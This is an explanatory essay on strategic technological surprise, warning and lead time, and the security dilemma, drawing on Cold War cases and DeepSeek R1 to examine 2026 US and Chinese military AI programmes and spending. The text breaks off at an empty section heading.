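# Strategic Surprise and the Race to Field Military AI First

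## What strategic surprise and lead time mean

Strategic surprise is an unexpected development that overturns the core assumptions behind a state's defence planning and forces a major response. The best-known cases are attacks, such as the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941 or the Hamas assault on Israel on 7 October 2023. A rival's new technology can have the same effect before any fighting begins, and fear of that has become a stated reason for fielding artificial intelligence (AI) quickly. Fielding a system means giving it to units that may use it in operations, not just demonstrating it.

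Much of the argument about a military AI race depends on "lead time", which has two meanings. It can mean the time a country needs to build and field a weapon, or how many months or years the country is ahead of a rival. AI might shorten one without changing the other, so evidence about how quickly a country can field a weapon is not enough to show how far ahead it is.

### What makes a surprise strategic

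Defence writers have traditionally used "strategic surprise" to mean that a rival acts unexpectedly and forces a state to change how it protects itself. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, extend the idea to technology in general in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*. They define a strategic technological surprise as a technological development that nobody in charge expected and that invalidates core planning assumptions, changes a whole strategic field, and therefore calls for a major response.

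They offer four criteria for the word "strategic". The first is who causes the surprise. A rival's new capability can qualify even if the United States had it first, as with the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949. The second is who is surprised, which has to be a decision maker responsible for the relevant policy. For that reason, the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 could count as a surprise in 2025, although it did not shock most AI researchers. The third is the level of disruption, which has to be deep in at least one domain. The fourth is context and response, meaning that the development has to warrant a major reaction or a change of policy.

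Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge that policymakers therefore partly decide, by how they react, whether a development was strategic, and they call that decision "somewhat discretionary". A government that answers a rival's AI programme with a large new budget makes the programme strategic under the definition, so the size of the budget cannot also serve as proof of the size of the threat.

Surprise attack and technological surprise overlap but differ. The victim of a surprise attack misjudges the timing, place or scale of a blow, which may come from familiar weapons. Wirtz (2024) explains in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* that the attacker gains a short period with no effective opponent on the scene. This advantage fades once the victim's forces arrive. In a technological surprise, even a fully alert victim may have no answer to the new technology until it builds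 one. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 falls in between. Washington knew that the Soviet missiles existed, but did not expect Moscow to put them within range of the continental United States.

Satellites, drones and social media have made it harder to prepare an attack unseen, as Matthew Slusher argues in *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. This openness probably reveals less about software. Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield, but not which targeting model the drones run.

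### Four types of technological surprise

When US intelligence officers, commanders and scientists met in 2009 to discuss technology surprise, they found that they had no standard definition of it. The proceedings, the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, list four types supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In the National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a committee advising the US Army used the same list and gave a historical example of each type.

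- **A scientific or engineering breakthrough.** Such surprises are rare. The committee's example is stealth aircraft, which the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began developing in secret in the 1970s to get past Soviet radar. The first of them, the F-117, played a decisive part in the 1991 Gulf War.
- **Secret progress that comes to light.** Here the committee cites the Bombe, the machine that helped British codebreakers read German Enigma messages.
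- **Faster progress than expected.** Germany and Britain both had radar in 1940. By the committee's account the British sets had greater range and accuracy, which let the Royal Air Force make the most of its few fighters in the Battle of Britain.
- **A new use of available technology.** The German army that invaded France in 1940 had none of its later heavy tanks. It won by concentrating the tanks it had in armoured divisions, with mechanised infantry and air support, at weak points in the French line.

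The Bombe is an awkward example of strategic surprise because Britain kept the machine secret until the mid-1970s, so Germany suffered its effects during the war without learning of it. The 2009 proceedings give a clearer example. At the end of the Cold War, more than 21 years after the Soviet Union had pledged to stop making biological agents, the United States learned that it had never stopped.

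AI fits the last two types best. Companies sell or publish general-purpose models that any military can adapt, which makes new uses more likely. A rival can also reach a known level of performance sooner than planners assumed. Secret progress is plausible too, because a military can change a weapon's software without changing its appearance. An unforeseen scientific breakthrough seems least likely while researchers publish so much of their work, though a laboratory could keep one secret.

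Experts on military surprise more broadly tend to agree. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told the National Academies committee that surprise usually lies in when and how someone deploys a technology. The strategist Colin Gray's *Transformation and Strategic Surprise* (2005) calls technological surprise improbable and the surprising use of common technology a near certainty. Both claims are judgements rather than counts of cases. The 2026 committee thinks research spending is best suited to dealing with breakthroughs and unexpectedly fast progress, so if AI surprises come largely from new uses, a bigger research budget covers only part of the risk.

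*Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), written for a board that advises the Pentagon, treats speed of fielding as a source of surprise in its own right. It describes how US planners can know about a rival's project and still misjudge when it will be ready for use, because they assume that the rival's procurement is as slow as their own. A rival may also care less about testing, safety or consistent performance, and so put a half-finished system into use years before the Pentagon would.

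### Why warnings fail

The historical record suggests that surprise is not rare, even when the signs are public. Langan Riekhof and Lin list four ways in which warning breaks down. An adversary may deceive, as Russia did when it passed off preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises. Analysts may see the evidence but rule out the event, as in 1968, when US analysts detected a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major offensive over the Tet holiday. Leaders may be busy with something else. Or agencies may each hold part of the evidence and not share it, as before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

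In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts concludes from mid-twentieth-century cases that intelligence services generally do warn of surprise attacks, and that the attacks succeed mainly because political leaders disbelieve the warnings. He had already argued in a 1978 article that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He also doubted that devil's advocates and worst-case analysis would help much, because he thought they either demand time that leaders do not have or create new problems while solving old ones. Langan Riekhof and Lin nonetheless recommend a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers, arguing more modestly that it would at least produce contingency plans.

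Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence at the US Naval War College, described a paradox of surprise attacks. "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems", he wrote, so a bolder plan may be safer for the attacker because the defender is less likely to believe it. Wirtz applies this paradox to 7 October. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the Hamas attack plan at least a year before, and in July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out parts of it, but officers judged the plan unrealistic. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence assessed that Hamas could breach the border barrier in a few places at most. Hamas broke through in about 30.

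The case supports Handel better than it supports Betts. Military officers did much of the dismissing, and Wirtz notes that it is unclear whether the plan reached civilian officials. The paradox concerns weak attackers facing strong victims, so it only partly applies to a technology race between large powers. Still, a leading power can make a similar mistake about a rival it believes is behind.

Handel also studied technological surprise, and one of his cases bears directly on whether to build first. In the Second World War, German scientists tested chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar, but Germany stopped the programme for fear that Britain would learn of the idea and devise a counter. Britain developed chaff anyway and used it against German air defences. Handel concluded that more than one side will develop any important weapon that can be developed, so a prudent government assumes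 that the enemy knows as much as it does and tries to stay a step ahead. One episode is weak evidence for such a general rule. If two governments follow it, each will build because it assumes that the other is building.

John and Stein think the problem arises later in the process. They argue that people do imagine most of the dangers, but that the Pentagon had no systematic way to decide which ones to act on and how far. They distinguish "known surprises", for which the evidence was clear but preparation was poor, from possibilities buried among hundreds of others. A rival's military use of AI now looks like a known surprise, though its date and form remain uncertain.

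More recent work holds that a warning can partly succeed. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, judges warnings by the quality of the analysis, whether they reach the right people and whether those people are receptive, and finds that a warning can do well on one measure and badly on another. Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) report *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, argue that surprise usually results from "integration lag", in which agencies have the signals but combine them and decide too slowly. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing, adversaries can corrupt them, and leaders can still misread or politicise the result.

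### Lead time, warning time and exposure

**Development lead time** is the time from deciding to build a capability to having it in usable service. US defence analysts often call it cycle time. *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times*, by Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, defines cycle time as the time it takes to develop, produce and field a new weapon system. Tate (2016) uses the two terms interchangeably in *Acquisition Cycle Time Defining the Problem Revised*.

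A **lead over a rival** is the time the rival needs to match a capability that one side already has. Suppose two countries each need 60 months to build the same system, and one starts 12 months before the other, so its lead is 12 months. If AI halves the development time for both and the starting dates don't change, each country finishes in 30 months and the lead is still 12 months. The lead can shrink even if the leader's development time stays the same. John and Stein point out that an adversary who steals secrets shortens its own lead time.

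**Warning time** is the time between the first recognised sign of a rival's capability and that capability's entry into service. A sign that leaders dismiss does not count as recognised. **Response time** is how long a state then needs to field a counter or an equivalent, including the time it spends deciding.

Governments have based whole defence policies on how much warning of war they expected. In 1919, as the chief of the Australian Army (2026) recalled in a speech, the British Cabinet adopted a rule that the country would have ten years' notice of a major war. Deep defence cuts followed, and the government abandoned the rule in 1932. Australia later assumed ten years' warning too. Its planners reasoned that any country in the region would need many years to build forces able to sustain major operations against Australia, according to a passage by Paul Dibb and Richard Brabin-Smith quoted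 in Defence Connect's *Did we really ‘lose’ our 10-year warning time?* Australia's warning time therefore came from its rivals' development lead time. The government dropped the assumption in 2020. According to Air University's *Australia's Defense Strategy*, the country then had to be better prepared in advance because it could no longer count on long lead times to develop a response once a threat appeared. The Australian estimate was for warning of a war rather than a single weapon, but the same reasoning applies to both.

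The terms fit together in one relation:

**Exposure = response time − warning time**

Warning time and response time both start at the first recognised sign of a rival's capability. Warning time ends when the rival fields the capability, and response time ends when the state fields its answer. The state is exposed between those two dates, unless its answer arrives first. If the answer is an equivalent system, the length of this exposure is the rival's lead.

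The following figures are an illustration, with invented numbers.

| Case | Response time (months) | Warning time (months) | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| AI halves both | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| AI halves only the warning | 60 | 9 | 51 |
| AI halves only the response | 30 | 18 | 12 |

Faster development by a rival can therefore increase surprise, because it usually leaves the state less time to notice. Faster development by the state itself can reduce surprise, because the state responds sooner. The net effect depends on how many months each side saves. In the illustration, losing nine months of warning cancels out a nine-month cut in response time, even though that cut is only 15 per cent.

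Participants at the 2009 National Academies meeting thought that most technical intelligence work looked about five years ahead, while a major new system took around 20 years to procure. If the first figure is the warning time and the second is the response time, the exposure is 15 years, though a counter to one weapon seldom needs a whole new system. The Cipher Brief's *Drone Wars* describes a much faster contest, where a new drone variant appears every week and a software update can defeat a jammer within hours, while the US acquisition system takes months to supply a counter. Warning time there is close to zero, so the exposure lasts about as long as the response takes.

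The relation measures the length of exposure in months, but not the harm done. Gray argues that the victim largely controls the effects of a surprise, even though the enemy controls the surprise itself, and he finds few cases in which strategic surprise brought decisive victory. On his view, forces that adapt well may be able to tolerate a long exposure. A government that is less confident of this and expects little warning can speed up its own development or start before it sees any sign of a rival's programme. Starting early is close to what Handel advised, but it means the government will sometimes arm against programmes that do not exist. In 2002 US intelligence assessed that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes, and after the invasion American forces found no evidence of them.

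## How fear of a rival's breakthrough turns into spending

A government that expects little warning of a rival's breakthrough has a reason to spend before it knows what the rival is building. Its planners see only part of the rival's work, assume the rest is threatening, and ask for money to counter it. The rival's planners then see only part of the new programme and reason the same way.

### From a hidden programme to a budget

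States hide the research that matters most to them. After Stalin decided in 1945 to push for an atomic bomb, the Soviet interior ministry kept tightening security. By March 1948, according to CIA field reports, no useful scientific information was leaving the country (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

Planners fill gaps in their knowledge of a rival with assumptions, and many think they have a duty to choose pessimistic ones. In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara said that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". He did not believe that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy US nuclear forces in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would maintain its retaliatory forces whatever Moscow intended. Planners who follow this rule do not cut spending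 when a rival's intentions seem less threatening.

Officials also have more to fear from missing a threat than from overstating one. The CIA closed its estimates office in late 1950, and Steury reports that critics cited the failure to predict the Soviet bomb more than any other specific fault. Overstating Soviet missile strength a decade later carried no such penalty. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, thinks belief in a "missile gap" may have helped decide the 1960 presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won after campaigning on the supposed gap.

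It can be rational to pay for a counter to a threat that probably isn't real. Suppose the counter costs C, the threat has a probability p of being real, and an unprepared state would lose L. If the counter would prevent the loss, it is worth buying whenever p × L is greater than C. In an invented example, a 5 per cent chance of losing $1,000 billion justifies spending up to $50 billion, so a $30 billion programme is worth buying even though the threat is 95 per cent likely to be imaginary.

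This calculation leaves out the rival's response. If the programme leads the rival to arm, and the expected harm from that is R, the test becomes p × L > C + R. An R of $25 billion reverses the decision. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders who overlook this harm think the only drawback of arms is the money spent, so when in doubt they "play it safe" and buy more. They may also treat a rival's alarm as evidence of guilt. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

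### When the security dilemma is mild and when it is severe

A security dilemma exists when steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even when no state wants a war. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten the coast, trade or colonies of any other state.

Jervis thinks the strongest force behind the dilemma is a state's fear of what will happen if it holds back while its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. He gives the American debate over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how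 much harm the United States would suffer while it was behind, and better intelligence about Soviet laboratories would not have settled that.

Jervis then asks whether attack is easier than defence, and whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The two answers combine to give four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
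| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Severe dilemma, with arms races likely and a temptation to strike first | Milder dilemma, in which states can often find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma as such, but aggression is possible and states must watch for it | Safest case, in which states can protect themselves without threatening others |

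He thought that most periods of history came closest to the top right of the table, and Europe before 1914 to the top left.

The balance between attack and defence also affects whether an arms race settles down. If defence is cheap, each side might answer $100 of new arms with only $50 of its own. An initial $100 then leads to a further $50, then $25, and total spending approaches $200. If each side has to spend $120 to answer $100, each round is larger than the last and the race has no natural end.

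Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and those beliefs can be wrong. Before the First World War, most leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argues that leaders who had known this would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory. The belief that the first country to field military AI will win could therefore make the security dilemma severe even if it is false.

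### Whether software makes the dilemma worse

Jervis was writing about ships, tanks and missiles. He expected peaceful states to get some warning because an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. He also thought inspection could calm fears by warning states of coming dangers.

Software weakens both safeguards. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but an air force can change a drone's software after they leave. A model that picks out targets may serve air defence one day and an attack the next, so a rival that sees it in service learns little about its owner's plans. Military AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, but its column is less clear because AI may help defenders as much as attackers. If it helps defenders more, the dilemma could stay fairly mild even though nobody can verify what the software does.

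Secrecy can also delay a reaction, since a rival cannot respond to an upgrade it has not noticed. Burr (2009), in an introduction to declassified documents on the first Soviet test, explains that the Soviet leadership hid its atomic project partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up. But planners who know they cannot see a rival's upgrades may assume the rival has already made them.

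AI research is less hidden than the atomic projects were. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, contrasts the closed state programmes of the twentieth century with today's open innovation, in which companies do most of the work and sell the results worldwide. A government can buy or download many of the models that its rival's armed forces might adapt. It can therefore judge the rival's general level fairly well, but it knows much less about particular weapons. Software still probably makes the dilemma worse on balance, mainly by making intentions harder to read.

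### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, sent to President Truman on 6 July 1948, the CIA called it "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would complete a bomb by mid-1950 but gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one. Later accounts sometimes overstate the error. Langan Riekhof and Lin put it at five years or more, although the example they cite is the July 1948 estimate.

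The analysts had based their timetable on the American project and believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Steury describes evidence of a larger supply that they discounted. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Such calcium can be used to separate uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys instead. The CIA had also learned that the highest Soviet authority was disturbed by the Soviet project's lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which would have made a late date look more likely.

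The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, surprised the United States and was one of the reasons for NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. It was also one of several influences on the American decision to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first US test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The two programmes must have overlapped, because nine months was too short to develop the Soviet weapon in response to the US test.

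American officials had underestimated the Soviet Union, but they soon began to overestimate it. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to targets in the north-western United States. But Burr notes that even two years later Soviet forces had very few atomic weapons they could deliver, and that larger-scale production started only in 1953.

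### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Experts had expected it, Moscow had announced its plans, and the satellite had no immediate military use. The public was shocked because Washington had told it to expect the first satellite to be American. Two months later, the first US attempt blew up on the launch pad.

Lehman describes a response to Sputnik much larger than anyone had foreseen. Within months the Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA, to speed up military innovation. NASA followed ten months after the launch, and a new education act paid for a large increase in scientific training. Congress raised the National Science Foundation's budget by 271 per cent in a year.

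The Pentagon also accelerated Polaris, a programme to launch nuclear missiles from submarines. Engineers took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a section with 16 missile tubes. The first boats went on patrol in 1960 instead of about 1965. A frightened government can evidently respond much faster, at least when most of the parts already exist.

Sputnik was more a political surprise than a technical one. It did show that Soviet rockets were powerful, but many people went further and assumed the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles in large numbers.

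### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

That assumption became the missile gap, the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Concern in the White House and Congress led the CIA to schedule three major estimates for late 1959, according to an internal agency history (CIA, 1975). Two of them started a dispute among the intelligence agencies over the size and pace of the Soviet programme.

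As late as May 1961 the CIA could not rule out as many as 450 Soviet missile launchers by mid-1963. That September, after the agencies had identified actual deployment sites, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961, State Department edition) made a "sharp downward revision". It put the existing force at 10 to 25 launchers and projected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. Air Force intelligence dissented, with figures of about 50 and 250 for the same dates, partly because it took Moscow's aggressive foreign policy as evidence of a substantial missile force. A later estimate in the same State Department series found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers at a single complex.

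McNamara recalled in a television interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that he and his deputy took only three or four weeks in early 1961 to find that the missile gap favored the United States. By his recollection, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, most of them not on missiles.

Congress still voted three times in 1961 to increase the defence budget, and by 1964 the United States had carried out the largest peacetime build-up in its history, according to Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned missile force rested on an exaggerated estimate and might encourage a Soviet build-up. His argument had little effect, and officials at a meeting in November 1961 set the number of ICBMs at 1,200, according to the military history website Weapons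 and Warfare. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers at sea.

### DeepSeek's R1, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin call the release a strategic shock because it overturned US policymakers' assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. According to a Hoover Institution summary of their work, the signs had been visible for months in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity, and the surprise resulted from a failure of imagination and engagement.

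DeepSeek's R1, like Sputnik, surprised politicians much more than specialists. Both were civilian demonstrations that people read as signs of military strength. R1 was good evidence that Chinese developers were closer to American ones than officials had thought, but it did not show that China had fielded a new weapon, and the shock is not a measure of how long the American lead was.

The response to R1 is harder to identify than the responses in the earlier cases. Sputnik led to new institutions whose founding can be dated. AI spending was already growing quickly before R1, and Cronin describes the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as new in 2020, so later increases could have come without R1. R1 may therefore not have caused the major response that Langan Riekhof and Lin's definition requires.

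### Whether worst-case planning creates the threat it fears

The four cases do not all support the same criticism of pessimistic planners. The 1949 bomb was a real capability that arrived earlier than expected. Sputnik and R1 were real achievements whose military significance was uncertain, while the missile gap did not exist.

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, is a good example for defenders of worst-case planning. In June 1947 the CIA's analysts calculated a "worst case" by assuming that the Soviet Union had a small pilot reactor and would progress as fast as the American project had. Their earliest date for a single bomb was January 1950, but the test came four months sooner. Burr reports that the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

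Jervis himself gives another argument in defence of arming. In the 1930s British leaders knew well that arming against Germany could provoke it. They treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and the policy failed disastrously. A government can understand the security dilemma and still not know whether its rival is frightened or aggressive.

Critics can answer with the missile gap, in which the United States built against a force that was mostly imaginary. In their September 1961 estimate, US intelligence agencies listed the growing number of protected American missile sites among the developments that would increasingly affect Soviet goals. A later estimate projected that the Soviet Union would have 205 to 235 ICBM launchers by mid-1964.

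There is stronger evidence that worst-case planning made the American response too large than that it created the Soviet programme. In 1961 the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along and were waiting for a better missile, so the Soviet build-up may not have been a reaction to the American one.

How provocative the spending is also depends on what a government buys. Jervis counted warning systems as defensive and considered missile submarines less provocative than land-based missiles, because one side's submarine missiles do not threaten the other's. By that standard, accelerating Polaris was one of the safer reactions to Sputnik. Spending on detection can be safer still. In September 1949, a US weather plane with special filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test, and in 1961 better intelligence reduced estimates of the missile gap.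 Training an AI model for a weapon leaves no such trace for an aircraft to collect.

### Budgets that fear does not explain

Some critics doubt that fear is the main cause of the spending. They argue that armed services, contractors and legislators want programmes for their own reasons and use the rival to justify them. Jervis allowed for this when he wrote that cooperation becomes especially hard if a military-industrial complex makes arms desirable in themselves.

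The missile gap gives this view some support. The Air Force, which stood to operate the new American ICBMs, also produced the highest estimates of Soviet ones. Shapley recounts that McNamara asked a colleague named Glass what number to request, and Glass said seven because the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee wanted seven. Above all, the build-up continued after the estimate behind it collapsed. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only cause, the plans should have shrunk when the estimate did.

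The Air Force's analysts may have been sincere, and officials still had reasons to worry in 1961. They expected the Soviet force to grow, and the Berlin crisis that year made war seem closer. Institutional interests also existed before Sputnik, so they cannot explain why the money for science rose so suddenly afterwards. Plausibly, fear determines when legislators release money, and established interests strongly influence what it buys. The Army's role in the space race fits this explanation. Washington had ordered it to stop work on a satellite launcher, but the Army quietly kept the option open, and in January 1958 its rocket put the first American satellite into orbit.

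## What drives military AI programmes in the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments both describe military AI as a contest they could lose. American officials present their country as a leader that might be overtaken, while Chinese officials present theirs as behind and at risk of being surprised. Either view can justify haste, but both countries also have other reasons for buying military AI.

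### The Pentagon's case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to behave as its makers and users intend. Hegseth estimated neither risk, so this comparison is an assumption behind the strategy.

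In the memorandum, Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" but never named China. He claimed that the United States already leads these adversaries in military AI, and attributed the race to the pace of American commercial innovation. He told officials to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law.

He also started seven "pace-setting projects".

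| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulation, to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
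| Project Grant | Change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", which the memorandum does not explain further |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading commercial models to the department's three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for the department's administrative work |

Open Arsenal has the clearest link to strategic surprise, because it would cut the time between learning of a rival's weapon and fielding a response. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents have the weakest link, because any large employer might want them even without a rival.

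President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wanted a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", and wrote that competitors had continued to deploy military AI with little regard for human oversight. But his first complaint was that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy and depended on single suppliers. He also ordered agencies to close a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, a problem that a government could have without any foreign competitor.

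The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, Trump required AI systems to be reliable and controllable and called for rigorous testing, so the policy aims for reliability and control as well as speed. He also told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. Better information could give earlier warning, which would weaken the case for building military AI to counter programmes nobody has seen.

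### The dispute with Anthropic

The push for speed led to a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had sold the models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

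Pentagon officials thought such limits could cause delays, since a commander might have to consult a company in the middle of an operation. NSPM-11 addresses this concern by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, block its use or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) alerted its clients to a further order to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy.

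Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. On that view, the limit helps prevent the military from fielding a weapon before it works. The Pentagon responded by excluding Anthropic, a leading developer, which left the armed forces with fewer of the advanced models that Hegseth wanted them to have quickly. NSPM-11 allows agencies to make exceptions of up to a year, which suggests that the White House saw this problem.

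### A new command and a record request

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is to have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate armed service, so that one organisation can buy drones and direct their use. He presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). He said the lesson of Ukraine was that the military needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that any one type of drone wins wars.

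The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress still has to authorise it, but according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command's planners say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not arrive. They intend to choose a commander by 7 January. The mission they describe includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than the weapons an enemy loses or uses up fighting them.

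The command would take over scattered drone efforts with a mixed history. The Pentagon launched one of them, Replicator, in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. By 2025 it was struggling, with no permanent home or steady funding, according to a commentary in Defense One (2026). The Pentagon then folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026.

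For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the same group, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this looks like the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The wider request included about $75 billion for drones and defences against them. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it also included $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, of which $46 billion was for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". ExecutiveGov describes the arsenal as government-owned secure data centres, supercomputers and AI chips.

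Congress may never approve most of this money. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on a separate $350 billion bill, which the administration hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigned $102.5 billion of that bill to "next generation technology and autonomy".

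By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress had run out of time for it, according to Beinart's *Coons: Congress 'Out Of Time' To Do Reconciliation* (2026). *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG.

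### "Intelligentised" warfare in China

Chinese military writers use the word *zhinenghua*, usually translated as "intelligentised", for warfare that uses AI throughout command, weapons, intelligence and logistics. They treat it as the third stage of modernisation, after mechanisation (engines, armour and aircraft) and informatisation (digital networks and precision weapons).

The Chinese government adopted the idea in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, which states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The paper acknowledges that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had not finished mechanising and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and it warns of "risks from technology surprise and growing technological generation gap". Both China and the United States therefore cite fear of technological surprise as a reason to modernise, and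 the Chinese text is more explicit about it.

In 2020 the Communist Party's leaders called for the PLA to pursue all three stages of its modernisation at once rather than one after another. At the party congress of October 2022 Xi Jinping asked for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. China's leaders have also set general military modernisation goals for 2027 and 2035, and officers have to show progress towards them whatever the United States does.

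In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania found that American military programmes had strongly influenced early PLA thinking about AI. The 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over a champion of the board game Go also made a deep impression on the PLA. Kania's title comes from a Chinese idea of a point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

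Doctrine is weak evidence of what an army can do, and purchases are a better guide. PLA writers work under party direction, and those who want money for a laboratory have reason to stress both the promise of AI and how far behind China is.

### What the PLA buys and spends

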